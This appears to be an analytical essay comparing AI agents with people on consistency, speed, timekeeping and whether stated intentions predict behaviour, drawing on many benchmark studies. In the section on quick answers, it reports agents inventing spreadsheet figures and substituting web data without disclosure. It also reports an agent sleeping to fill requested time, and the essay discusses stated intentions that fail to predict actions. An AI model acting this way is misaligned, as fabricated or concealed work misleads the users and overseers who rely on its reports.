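An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Average outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the paper. The least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. The preprint's scores are not comparable with these because its formula gave zero to any task with mixed results. The preprint's agents could also get some of the GAIA answers from a file they could open and from public websites.

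Princeton's tracker has a separate page for each agent. *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* cover two OpenAI models released about four months apart.

| Measure on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeeded | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Similarity in the mix of actions | 0.857 | 0.883 |
| Similarity in the order of actions | 0.754 | 0.815 |
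| Share of accuracy kept after rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Confidence higher on a success than on a failure | 0.567 | 0.720 |

The paper describes five runs per task, but these success rates and consistency scores fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks. If so, GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six tasks and GPT-5.5 on five. The newer model succeeded far more often, but its success was unpredictable on almost as many tasks. Rabanser and colleagues find the same pattern across 24 months of releases, in which accuracy rose steadily but consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

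The open web makes agents less consistent. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a combined consistency score of 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, which involves the open web. The score counts the actions and resources an agent used as well as its results. Some of the inconsistency on τ-bench may come from the simulated customer, whose wording can change between runs.

The action scores in the table reflect what Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern, in which agents tend to use the same kinds of action on every run but in a different order. One run might check the fare rules and then cancel the booking, while another cancels first and checks afterwards. Both runs have the same mix of actions, but the second could harm the customer by cancelling the booking before finding out that the fare is non-refundable.

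After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. The last row of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Random ratings would score 0.5, so GPT-5.2's confidence was nearly useless for finding its failures, and GPT-5.5's was somewhat better. On τ-bench, most models' confidence ratings were no better than chance at separating successes from failures.

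### Eight successes in a row

An agent that succeeds with probability p on each run succeeds on all of k independent runs with probability

p^k

If its errors are independent, an agent that handles nine refunds in ten correctly (p = 0.9) would get through eight customers (k = 8) without a mistake about 43% of the time.

That is right if every refund is equally hard and the runs fail independently, but usually neither is true. Suppose instead that the agent handles nine of ten equally common kinds of refund perfectly and always gets the tenth wrong. Its average is still 90%, but it succeeds on all eight runs for nine of the ten kinds. The share of tasks an agent solves on all k runs is the average of p^k over the tasks, where p is its success rate on each task. This share is never lower than the average success rate raised to the power k.

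GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of its runs. If every run had that same independent chance of success, three runs of a task would all succeed about 50% of the time. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5's scores imply that it solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time, or about 70%. Many of its failures were therefore concentrated in a few tasks.

How a supervisor should respond to failures depends on whether they are independent. If they were, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would succeed at least once in three runs 99.9% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise the success. But retrying doesn't help with a kind of refund that the agent always gets wrong, and the remedy is to give those refunds to someone else. Runs can also fail together for outside reasons, such as a broken booking system.

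### Rewording the request

To test sensitivity to wording, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. They divided each agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1. Across the 15 agents, this score ranges from 0.76 to 0.96. Rewording lowered accuracy more on GAIA, where an agent that misreads a question can run the wrong search and base later steps on it. Princeton's *Robustness on GAIA* lists scores from 0.70 to 0.94 even for the eight agents with the best overall robustness.

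GPT-5.2's success rate on τ-bench fell by about eight percentage points after rewording. That is two tasks out of 26, and the drop could be due to chance, since about six of its tasks had mixed results anyway. GPT-5.5's average success rate did not fall, but it may have solved some different tasks, since the measure compares only overall success rates.

Some of the rewording also changed the task. One original question in the paper is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version mentions France and Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the country or its capital. Rewordings like this would make agents look less sensitive to wording than they are.

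Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical faults but struggle when tasks are reworded. The difference may be partly an artefact of how the faults were simulated. The researchers made 20% of tool calls go wrong, but in the paper's outline of the code, the software then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. If the tests ran this way, the agent had to deal with an error in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), whereas it faced the new wording from the start of every reworded task.

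### How inconsistent people are

HABD is right that people vary, and they probably vary more than most managers think. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an audit at an insurance company in which underwriters independently set premiums for the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55% of the pair's average, roughly the gap between premiums of $9,500 and $16,700. A customer's price therefore depended heavily on which underwriter was free. For claims adjusters, the median difference was 43%.

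Experts can also judge the same case differently on different occasions. In a 2016 *Harvard Business Review* article on noise, Kahneman and his co-authors cite a study in which software developers estimated the time needed for the same tasks on two different days. Their two estimates differed by 71% on average. When pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsy results twice, their ratings had a correlation of only 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

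*Noise* separates these effects:

total noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

Level noise arises because some underwriters generally charge more than others. Pattern noise comes from lasting personal reactions to particular kinds of case, such as one underwriter's distrust of restaurants. Occasion noise is the difference between the same person's judgments of the same case on different days.

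Repeated runs of one agent correspond only to occasion noise, so the 55% from the insurance audit is not a fair comparison. The developers and pathologists are a better match, but the comparison is still rough because they may have remembered their earlier answers and a percentage difference between estimates doesn't convert into a pass rate. Rabanser and colleagues' results count against HABD's picture of agents that never vary. They don't establish whether an agent is more consistent than one experienced clerk, because the study didn't have people repeat the tasks.

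### Applying the same rule at scale

Sen and Jakkaraju (2025) make a more careful argument for consistent agents in *When Should AI Follow?* They point out that as people face more decisions, they rely increasingly on recent events, because memory and attention are limited. An algorithm, whatever its rule, applies that rule the same way to the thousandth decision as to the first.

In one simulation, a "human" and a "machine" each make a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each decision depends on whether a weighted average of past decisions is above a fixed threshold. The human gives recent decisions more weight, while the machine weights all those in its memory window equally. This makes the machine steadier, but also makes it continue the pattern of decisions it inherits. The pair does best when the machine takes over from a human who has been doing well. If the human has been doing badly, the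 machine carries on in the same way, and a successor that decides at random does better than the machine.

The simulation doesn't test whether real agents behave like this. Sen and Jakkaraju say that current AI systems do not update by equal weighting, and they accept that a sceptical reader could treat the model as a general comparison of searchers with more and less recency bias.

Ordinary software that scores ten thousand loan applications doesn't get tired or hungry, and it gives identical applications identical scores. The same is largely true of a language model that handles each application in a new session. The model applies the same policy each time and retains nothing from earlier applications, so the only remaining inconsistency is the run-to-run variation described above.

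It holds less well when one agent works through many cases in a single session. The model's parameters don't change, but its context does, because it now contains earlier cases and the agent's own decisions about them. An identical refund request at the start and at the end of the session is no longer an identical input. (The agent may also drift away from its goal, which is a separate problem.)

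An agent can also favour recent events and still apply the same rule every time. The models in Horowitz and Plonsky's gambling experiments mostly followed the last round's payoffs more closely than people did, the opposite of the pattern in Sen and Jakkaraju's simulation.

On GAIA's harder questions, some models' results became more consistent, while others' became less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that some of the increases in consistency came from models failing every time.

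### Many copies and many people

The case that agents are consistent is strongest for copies of one model. Copies given the same instructions don't differ in overall strictness (level noise) or in how they judge particular kinds of business, such as restaurants (pattern noise). A company that replaced its underwriters with one agent would remove most of the price differences that depend on who handles the file, but it would also apply that agent's mistakes to every customer.

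Runs of the same model are recognisable even when their results differ. *AgentHabit* (2026) labels agents' behaviour on everyday tasks and trains a simple classifier to identify the model from those labels. On new tasks, the classifier matched runs to models correctly 92.2% of the time across 28 pairs of models, where guessing would score 50%. This shows that the models' habits differed reliably from one another, but not that runs of the same model were nearly identical.

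Different models still have much in common. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave people and a range of language models standard tests of creativity. The models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, even after the researchers controlled for differences in structure. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, a larger one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. The models sampled tokens with plenty of randomness (temperature 1), but this mostly changed the wording rather than the metaphor. The narrow spread of most models' results in the potion game also fits this pattern.

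Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

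The last finding may overstate how often models share errors. If the answer key is wrong, two models that are both right count as sharing an error, and such cases make up a larger share of a very accurate model's recorded errors. The study also compares models with chance rather than with people, who share misconceptions too. It is therefore good evidence that models' errors are not independent, but weaker evidence that they overlap more than people's do. Wenger and Kenett compare models with people directly, but on creative answers, which have no answer key.

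Shared errors limit the value of asking more copies. If n judgments each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If 100 judgments are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), their average has 1% of the variance of a single judgment. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the figure stays above 50% however many judgments are averaged, so a hundred copies of an agent are about as useful as two independent people. The correlation also matters when one agent checks another's work.

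The same correlation can affect people who never see the agents. If a clerk wrongly turns down an application, the applicant can try another company, where a different clerk may decide differently. But if the companies all screen applications with similar models, the next company is more likely to make the same mistake.

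## How fast agents and people work

An agent can take very different amounts of time to get the same result. In *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cleaned up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet five times and got full marks each time. It took 97 seconds in a run where it entered formulas row by row, and 40 seconds in another where it selected all the rows and filled them with a single formula.

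This is hard to reconcile with HABD's claim that an agent's *latency* (the delay before it responds) is predictable. Zhang and colleagues also expect an agent's efficiency to rise in proportion to its computing power.

### Where the time goes

An agent's time on a task is the sum of what it spends on each step k:

T = Σ_k (q_k + c_k / s + n_k / r + w_k)

Here q is the time a request queues for a server, c is the context length, s is the speed at which the model reads the context, n is the number of tokens the model writes, r is its writing speed, and w is the time the agent waits for its tools. Each time the agent retries a failed action, it adds another step to the sum.

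Hardware largely determines s and r. But the number of steps and the amount of writing depend on what the agent chooses to do, which varies from run to run. Queueing time depends on how many other customers are using the service, and tool time often depends on a website that someone else runs.

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) illustrates how much speed depends on the set-up. Writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds through a rented service with network delays, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. So HABD is right that hardware matters, but customers who rent a model rarely know what it runs on, and some providers sell the same model at more than one speed.

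People spend time reading, thinking, typing, checking and resting, and typing alone can take up much of it. At 40 words a minute, a 1,000-word report takes 25 minutes to type, while a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces the same text in less than half a minute. But a person who clicks a button sees at once whether it worked, while an agent has to fetch a new screenshot and wait for the model to process it before doing anything else.

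These rounds of looking and acting are slow. Astra, on its lowest reasoning setting, averaged 89.5 seconds per task on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of everyday jobs on a Linux desktop. The desktop took only 13.8 of those seconds, and the model and its harness took the rest, at about 13 seconds for each of roughly six rounds. Changing the number of rounds can therefore change the total time a great deal, as other results from Aggarwal and colleagues confirm.

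| Agent | What changed | Average time before | Average time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low effort | The desktop returned screenshots in milliseconds instead of seconds | 89.5 s | 99.0 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Reasoning effort rose from low to medium | 492 s | 268 s |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | The model ran in the Codex harness instead of a simpler one | 74 s | 145 s |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | The agent could take only one action per response | 127 s | 183 s |

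The faster desktop slowed Astra down because screenshots arrived before programs had redrawn their windows. In one case Astra opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot without it, and requested a new one 5.8 seconds later. Gemini was faster at medium effort than at low effort, even though it wrote 2.6 times as many tokens, because it needed about 33 calls to the model instead of 56. At low effort it had kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. HABD does not predict that better equipment can slow an agent down or that more computation can speed it up.

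HABD's claim is better supported for averages than for single tasks. Across five runs of the 50 tasks, Astra's average time ranged only from 86 to 92 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds. Averaging over 50 tasks shrinks independent variation by a factor of √50, or about 7, so the time for a typical single task probably varies by around 15 seconds from run to run. An operator can therefore predict how long a day's work will take far better than when a particular job will finish. Averaging makes people's times more predictable in the same way.

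### A ten-minute coding job

The only timings that Zhang and colleagues report come from their small programming job, a script for analysing network traffic.

| Phase | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | 17 s | 15 s |
| First check | 8.2 s | 300 s |
| Revision | 17 s | 120 s |
| Final check | 26 s | 180 s |
| Total | 68.2 s | 615 s |

The agent finished nine times as fast as the person because it checked and revised the code faster. Its automated checking and revision took 51 seconds, while the person spent 600 of their 615 seconds on this work. A language model wrote the code for both, and the person's was ready slightly sooner.

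Whether the agent's speed is an advantage depends on what each set of checks would catch. An eight-second automated check can find a syntax error, but someone who reads the code for five minutes may also notice that it analyses the wrong traffic. Zhang and colleagues call the two scripts functionally equivalent but don't report which errors either side found. They also credit the people with adapting their script to its surroundings. The human times are suspiciously round, at exactly five, two and three minutes.

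### The same work done by people and agents

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison, using 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks included matching invoices, checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page. The researchers estimate from a US government database of occupations that these five skills cover 71.9% of the daily work in 287 occupations that use computers.

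Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task, which gave 48 recordings. They could use any software, including AI. Four agents also did each task, which gave another 64 recordings. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, the open-source harness OpenHands with GPT-4o, and OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4. All date from 2025 or earlier.

The raw recordings were lists of mouse and keyboard actions with screenshots. Even after the researchers merged consecutive keystrokes, people's recordings averaged 981 actions and agents' averaged 34. The gap is mostly due to what counts as one action, since an agent can write an entire file in a single action.

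To make the recordings comparable, the researchers converted them into workflows. Software compared each screenshot with the next and marked a boundary wherever the picture changed a lot. A language model then merged neighbouring segments that belonged together, described the goal of each, and grouped them into larger steps. For example, widening columns, making a header bold and adding borders became a single step, formatting a sheet. A model then matched steps between workflows, and the researchers corrected the matches by hand.

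Wang and colleagues report that people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, and that 99.8% of the shared steps came in the same order. The 83.0% figure is hard to interpret because their detailed results give 74.6% for all person-agent pairs, and 84.4% for pairs in which the agent got to the end and the person worked without AI. Pairs of people shared 83.5%. Agents that get to the end therefore seem to take much the same steps as people, but agents in general share fewer steps with people than people share with each other.

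Agents' work also resembles people's only at a high level. Agents wrote programs in 93.8% of their runs, even to design a logo, while people mostly used applications such as Excel, PowerPoint and Figma. When the researchers compared the smaller steps within each matched step, agents shared 34.9% of these smaller steps with people who also wrote programs and 7.1% with people who didn't.

On tasks that both agents and people completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time, making them about 8.5 times as fast. The figure for all tasks was 88.6%, so the agents' advantage didn't come from giving up early on tasks they failed. The paper's introduction gives a saving of up to 96.6%, but that is the reduction in the number of actions. The times for ChatGPT Agent and Manus may each be off by up to a minute because those products don't show exact timestamps.

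The freelancers also charged more, at an average of $24.79 per task. The OpenHands agents cost $0.94 with GPT-4o (96.2% less) and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4 (90.4% less), not including the cost of having someone check the work.

### Quick answers and invented ones

The agents' work needed checking, because their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% below people's when Wang and colleagues scored both with programs that tested several checkpoints in each task. These figures appear to be percentage points, since people averaged 84.6% and the four agents between 34.5% and 53.0%. The gap varied a lot between kinds of work.

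| Skill | People | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9% |
| Engineering | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7% |
| Computation | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4% |
| Writing | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7% |
| Design | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0% |

The best agent nearly matched people at writing, but there were only two writing tasks, both with a fairly fixed structure. Agents did poorly at engineering, often because they couldn't configure a working environment or start a server. ChatGPT Agent also had trouble accessing the test websites.

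Some failures were worse than a missing answer because the agent used invented or substituted data. In a task that involved copying figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, an agent that couldn't read the images made up plausible figures and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this, even in its written reasoning. In another case, an agent couldn't extract numbers from the company reports a user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead. Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding an agent in training for producing an output, without checking how it got there, may encourage invention.

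Inventing a number is quicker than reading a bill, so time saved on a failed task is worth little. Suppose a person takes T_h to do a job, an agent takes T_a, checking the agent's work takes c, and the person redoes the job whenever the agent has failed. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time is

T_a + c + (1 − p) × T_h

For a job that takes a person an hour, the averages in this study give about 7 minutes for the agent's work and 32 minutes for redoing its failures. Delegating the job therefore saves time only if checking the agent's work takes less than about 21 minutes. This estimate is rough because the success rates include partial credit, and it assumes that the check catches every failure. Finding an invented figure may require rereading all the bills, which could take as long as doing the job. Delegating to a newer agent with a higher p would save much more time.

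The freelancers sometimes did more than the task required. Two thirds of those who designed a landing page made it work on phones and tablets as well as laptops, which no agent did. The freelancers spent some of their extra time on work that the scoring programs may not have measured.

About a quarter of the freelancers' workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps, such as getting ideas for a design, worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. People who had AI do the whole task were 17.7% slower, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging its output. But only a quarter of the AI users were in this second group, so the slowdown seems to be based on about three workflows. The freelancers also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the less expert ones were more likely to have it do the whole task, so they might have been slow without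 AI too.

The Manus agent failed a data analysis job because it couldn't navigate a file-sharing site. In one trial, a person fetched the files first, and Manus then completed the analysis correctly. The job took 68.7% less time than the person had needed alone.

### Working through a screen

Agents in that study were fast partly because they avoided graphical interfaces. In 2025, agents that had to use them could be extremely slow. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, and estimates that someone with basic computer skills would need less than 30 seconds.

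On 39 OSWorld tasks, Agent S2 and GTA1, two leading open-source agents of the day, spent only about 3% and 1% of their time, respectively, taking screenshots and carrying out actions. Nearly all the rest went on calls to large models, which planned each action and then judged the options or reviewed the result.

Later steps took up to three times as long as early ones, because each request included a record of everything the agent had done so far. If the time per step rises steadily to three times its initial value, the average step takes twice as long as the first. Unnecessary steps therefore take up time themselves and also make every later step slower. The leading agents took between 2.7 and 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. However, Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the necessary steps by hand as the shortest route to each goal, and ordinary users would take extra steps too.

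The best agents have since become much faster. Astra averaged 89.5 seconds, compared with a published human reference of about 112 seconds for OSWorld, and scored 90.8% to people's 72.4%. These results aren't directly comparable, because the human figures cover all 369 tasks of the original benchmark, while Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra on 50 tasks they had selected as representative. Still, with an average of a minute and a half, delays like those of 2025 can't be the normal experience.

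Other current agents remain slow. Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), matched one of Astra's scores on the same 50 tasks but took 4.4 times as long. The differences matter more on longer jobs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that its tasks take agents over 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version. In the tests by Aggarwal and colleagues, Astra on its high setting averaged about 15 minutes on these tasks and scored 75.0%, while Kimi K3 on its maximum setting averaged 80 minutes and scored 28.5%.

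### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a widely quoted *time horizon* for many models. The usual headline figure is the length of task that an agent completes in half of its attempts. A horizon of four hours refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the agent works. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that METR uses the time a task takes people as a proxy for its difficulty.

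The calculation fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. Its chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t is roughly

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. The agent's own running time doesn't appear in the formula. An agent that does a one-hour task in seven minutes and another that takes all day over it would have the same horizon, provided they succeeded equally often. A longer horizon means that an agent can handle harder tasks, and it may well be slower at them.

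### Agents' sense of time

A supervisor may not get a reliable answer by asking an agent how long a job will take. Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate this for 68 short tasks. GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time, and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. Two small open models tended to guess too low, and their guesses were not significantly related to the actual times.

The larger models estimated times that would have been right for a person doing the work. They were trained on a lot of text about how long jobs take people, but their input contains no measure of their own speed. Their estimates after finishing were not much better. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for responses that had taken 8, and in longer tasks with tools it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken 10 minutes.

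Newer agents can check a clock, and some use it well. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave three agents 222 tasks and asked them to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. The agents could stop at any time.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which runs missed it | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1 times |
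| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9 times |

The last column comes from a model in which running time is proportional to the requested time raised to a power b. An agent that followed instructions exactly would have a b of 1. Astra's was 0.90, Sol's 0.58 and Fable's 0.24. Fable ran over on short requests and stopped early on long ones, which resembles people's known tendency to overestimate short intervals and underestimate long ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko give a simpler explanation, which is that Fable mostly takes as long as the task needs, whatever the instruction. Fable followed requests much more closely on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve.

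Finishing on time doesn't guarantee that an agent worked the whole time. In 14 of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then ran a command to sleep until the time was up. (Anyone who has had a job with fixed hours may sympathise.)

The agents still mostly overestimated how long their work would take. People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, a mistake known as the *planning fallacy*. After a run, the agents estimated the elapsed time fairly well from their records. When the researchers removed the time cues from those records, the typical error roughly doubled for Fable and grew fivefold for Sol. That suggests the agents relied on those cues rather than on an internal sense of time.

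Agents also have to judge how much time has passed between messages. If a user asks for a share price and asks again an hour later, the agent should look it up again, but it needn't do so for the radius of the Earth. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) built 1,864 conversations that ended in a question the agent might need to look up again, each in three versions with a short, medium or long gap before that question. At least five people judged whether the agent should use a tool again or answer from what it already had.

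The researchers kept only the cases on which people clearly agreed. They then averaged each model's success rate on cases where people wanted the model to look again and on cases where they didn't, so that guessing would score 50%. Without timestamps, the models scored close to 50%, because a conversation with a gap of a minute then looks identical to one with a gap of a day. Even when every message carried the time, no model passed 65%. Cheng and colleagues found that further training on such cases could help, while instructions alone did little for most models. The models they tested date from 2025 or earlier. Astra's timekeeping suggests that newer ones may do better, but following a requested duration is a different skill from knowing when information is out of date.

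### One agent and many copies

A slow agent can still get a lot done if there are enough copies of it. If each of N copies takes time T per task, together they finish

N / T

tasks per unit of time. The agent that needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs would manage five such edits an hour, while a person at 30 seconds each would manage 120. Twenty-four copies of the agent would match the person's output, and a thousand would finish 5,000 edits an hour. Everyone who asked for an edit would still wait 12 minutes for it. In practice the wait could grow, because the copies may queue for the same servers. People may also be unable to check work at that rate.

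Dividing a single task among copies helps less, because some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel, N copies speed the task up by at most

1 / ((1 − f) + f / N)

If half the work has to be done one step at a time, even a million copies of an agent can't quite double the speed. One agent can't format a report, for example, until another has found the figures for it.

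Parallel work can even make an agent slower. At each step, GTA1 prompts a model for several possible actions at once, then uses a model to choose one. On one task, creating a user account with restricted access, Agent S2 took 40 minutes and GTA1 took almost twice as long, although it needed only four more steps. The two agents also ran on different models, but Abhyankar and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the parallel planning and repeated judging. GTA1 was more accurate overall, so the extra computation led to better decisions but took more time.

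## Whether stated intentions predict behaviour

Agents often misjudge how long their work will take, but a supervisor may care more about what they will do. For example, an airline could ask its agent whether it would ever refund a non-refundable fare to a customer who kept insisting. A "no" is useful only if agents that answer "no" also tend to refuse the refund. Psychologists have studied the same problem in people for about fifty years and found that intentions predict behaviour moderately well.

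### What people intend and what they do

The standard account of how intentions lead to action is Icek Ajzen's *theory of planned behaviour*. In this theory, a woman's intention to cycle to work depends on her attitude (whether she thinks cycling is pleasant or good for her), the social pressure she feels, and how much control she thinks she has, given her bike and the route. A stronger intention makes her more likely to cycle, and so does more control.

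Psychologists test whether intentions predict behaviour by asking people if they intend to do a specific thing and checking later whether they did it. *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour* (Armitage and Conner, 2001) combined 185 such studies. The correlation between intention and behaviour was about 0.47, so intentions accounted for about 22% of the variance in behaviour (0.47²). The theory as a whole accounted for 27%. If half of a group intended to cycle and half ended up cycling, a correlation of 0.47 would mean that nearly three quarters of those who intended to cycle did so, along with just over a quarter of the others.

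A newer review, *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025), reports a slightly lower average correlation between intentions and behaviour, 0.42 across 465 studies. In the studies that controlled for past behaviour, the average was 0.22. Someone who has cycled for years will both intend to cycle and do it, so some of the correlation reflects what people were already doing.

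Experiments can show whether intentions themselves affect behaviour. Webb and Sheeran (2006) collected 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group, in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, while behaviour changed by only 0.36. Stronger intentions may not account for all of that 0.36. Conner and Norman point out that another 15 experiments barely changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20, so the treatments probably also worked in other ways, such as by making people more confident.

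*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) attributes most of the gap between intentions and behaviour to people who mean to act and then don't. One reason is forgetting. In one experiment the paper describes, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to do something they had intended to do only five seconds earlier, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. People also miss opportunities, especially brief ones, and competing impulses get in the way. When researchers primed drivers with the goal of moving fast, the drivers were worse at keeping to their intention to drive safely. Habit can also bypass an intention, as when someone who means to cycle gets into the car as usual.

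Intentions predict behaviour better if they stay the same. In one study that Conner and Norman cite, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 for people with stable intentions and 0.27 for people with unstable ones.

Some of these causes don't apply well to agents. An agent can't forget a plan that is still in its context, but it loses an unsaved plan when the session ends, which is a more complete kind of forgetting than most people ever experience.

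### Why following a policy is not enough

In HABD, agents have no gap between stated intentions and behaviour. Zhang and colleagues write that agents' behaviours "strictly comply with policy functions", apart from program errors and noise.

But every agent complies with its policy by definition, even one whose words are worthless as a guide to its acts. Suppose the airline's agent says in an interview that it would never refund a non-refundable fare, and the next day refunds one to a customer who complains loudly. The same policy π produced both outputs, from different contexts:

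words: drawn from π(· | interview)
acts: drawn from π(· | complaint)

The policy might assign a 99% probability to answering "never" in the interview and a 99% probability to giving the refund after the complaint. The agent would then follow its policy on both days, with no program error to detect and a complete log, even though its action contradicted its answer. In the same sense, people always follow their own brains, even when they don't do what they said they would.

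The claim would mean more for a refund script, because an auditor can check the script's actions against a written rule. A language model's policy comes from training, and nobody wrote it down. An airline can write instructions for its agent and treat those as the standard, but an agent can break instructions without any program error.

A supervisor therefore needs to know whether what an agent says in one context predicts what it does in another. This has to be tested, and the results could differ between models and between kinds of behaviour.

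### Eleven models and four tasks

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the most direct test of whether stated intentions predict behaviour. Some of the same researchers had already found that models give coherent answers to personality questionnaires, but that these answers fail to predict the models' behaviour. The type of questionnaire may partly explain this, since broad traits predict specific acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20.

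The new study therefore compared two kinds of self-report. One was the Big Five, a standard inventory of personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. The other, based on the theory of planned behaviour, covered the exact behaviour that the researchers would measure. On the first, a model might rate its own caution, and on the second, its intention to turn over cards carefully in this particular game.

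Eleven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, each did four tasks. The specific questionnaire had two versions for every task, each describing a different approach.

| Task | What the model did | Approaches in the two questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of up to 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some would win points and some would lose them | Avoid losses, or seek gains |
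| Sycophancy | Answered 52 moral dilemmas, read an opinion that conflicted with each answer, and answered again | Judge independently, or defer when uncertain |
| Honesty | Answered 30 factual questions with a confidence rating, then reviewed each answer and rated it again | Calibrate confidence, or keep it stable |
| Implicit bias | Took a text version of a word association test covering six areas of stereotyping | Categorise without bias, or quickly and by intuition |

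"Honesty" here means having a well-founded level of confidence and has nothing to do with lying.

The researchers ran each model with 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and a short general instruction. With two questionnaires, this gave about 54 observations per model and task. They scored how well the model's behaviour fitted the approach described in the questionnaire, then correlated that score with how strongly the model had endorsed the approach. They never told the models to act consistently with their questionnaire answers.

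When the questionnaire and the task were in the same session, the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.25. Excluding the implicit-bias task, where the correlation was negative, the average was 0.40. The table gives the main result for each task (attitude for honesty and intention for the others) and the result when the researchers moved the questionnaire to a separate session. The last two columns show how well answers and behaviour each matched across the two kinds of session.

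| Task | Words and acts, same session | Words and acts, separate sessions | Stability of words | Stability of acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Within one session, the average correlation between stated intentions and behaviour ranged from 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from the same company. The more strongly Sonnet had endorsed an approach, the less well its behaviour tended to fit it. An average across models is therefore little help to someone supervising one of them.

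Personality scores barely predicted behaviour. On risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the most predictive trait for each task had a correlation of 0.06 or 0.07 with behaviour. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three were statistically significant, when about four would be expected by chance, and two of the three effects were opposite to the expected direction.

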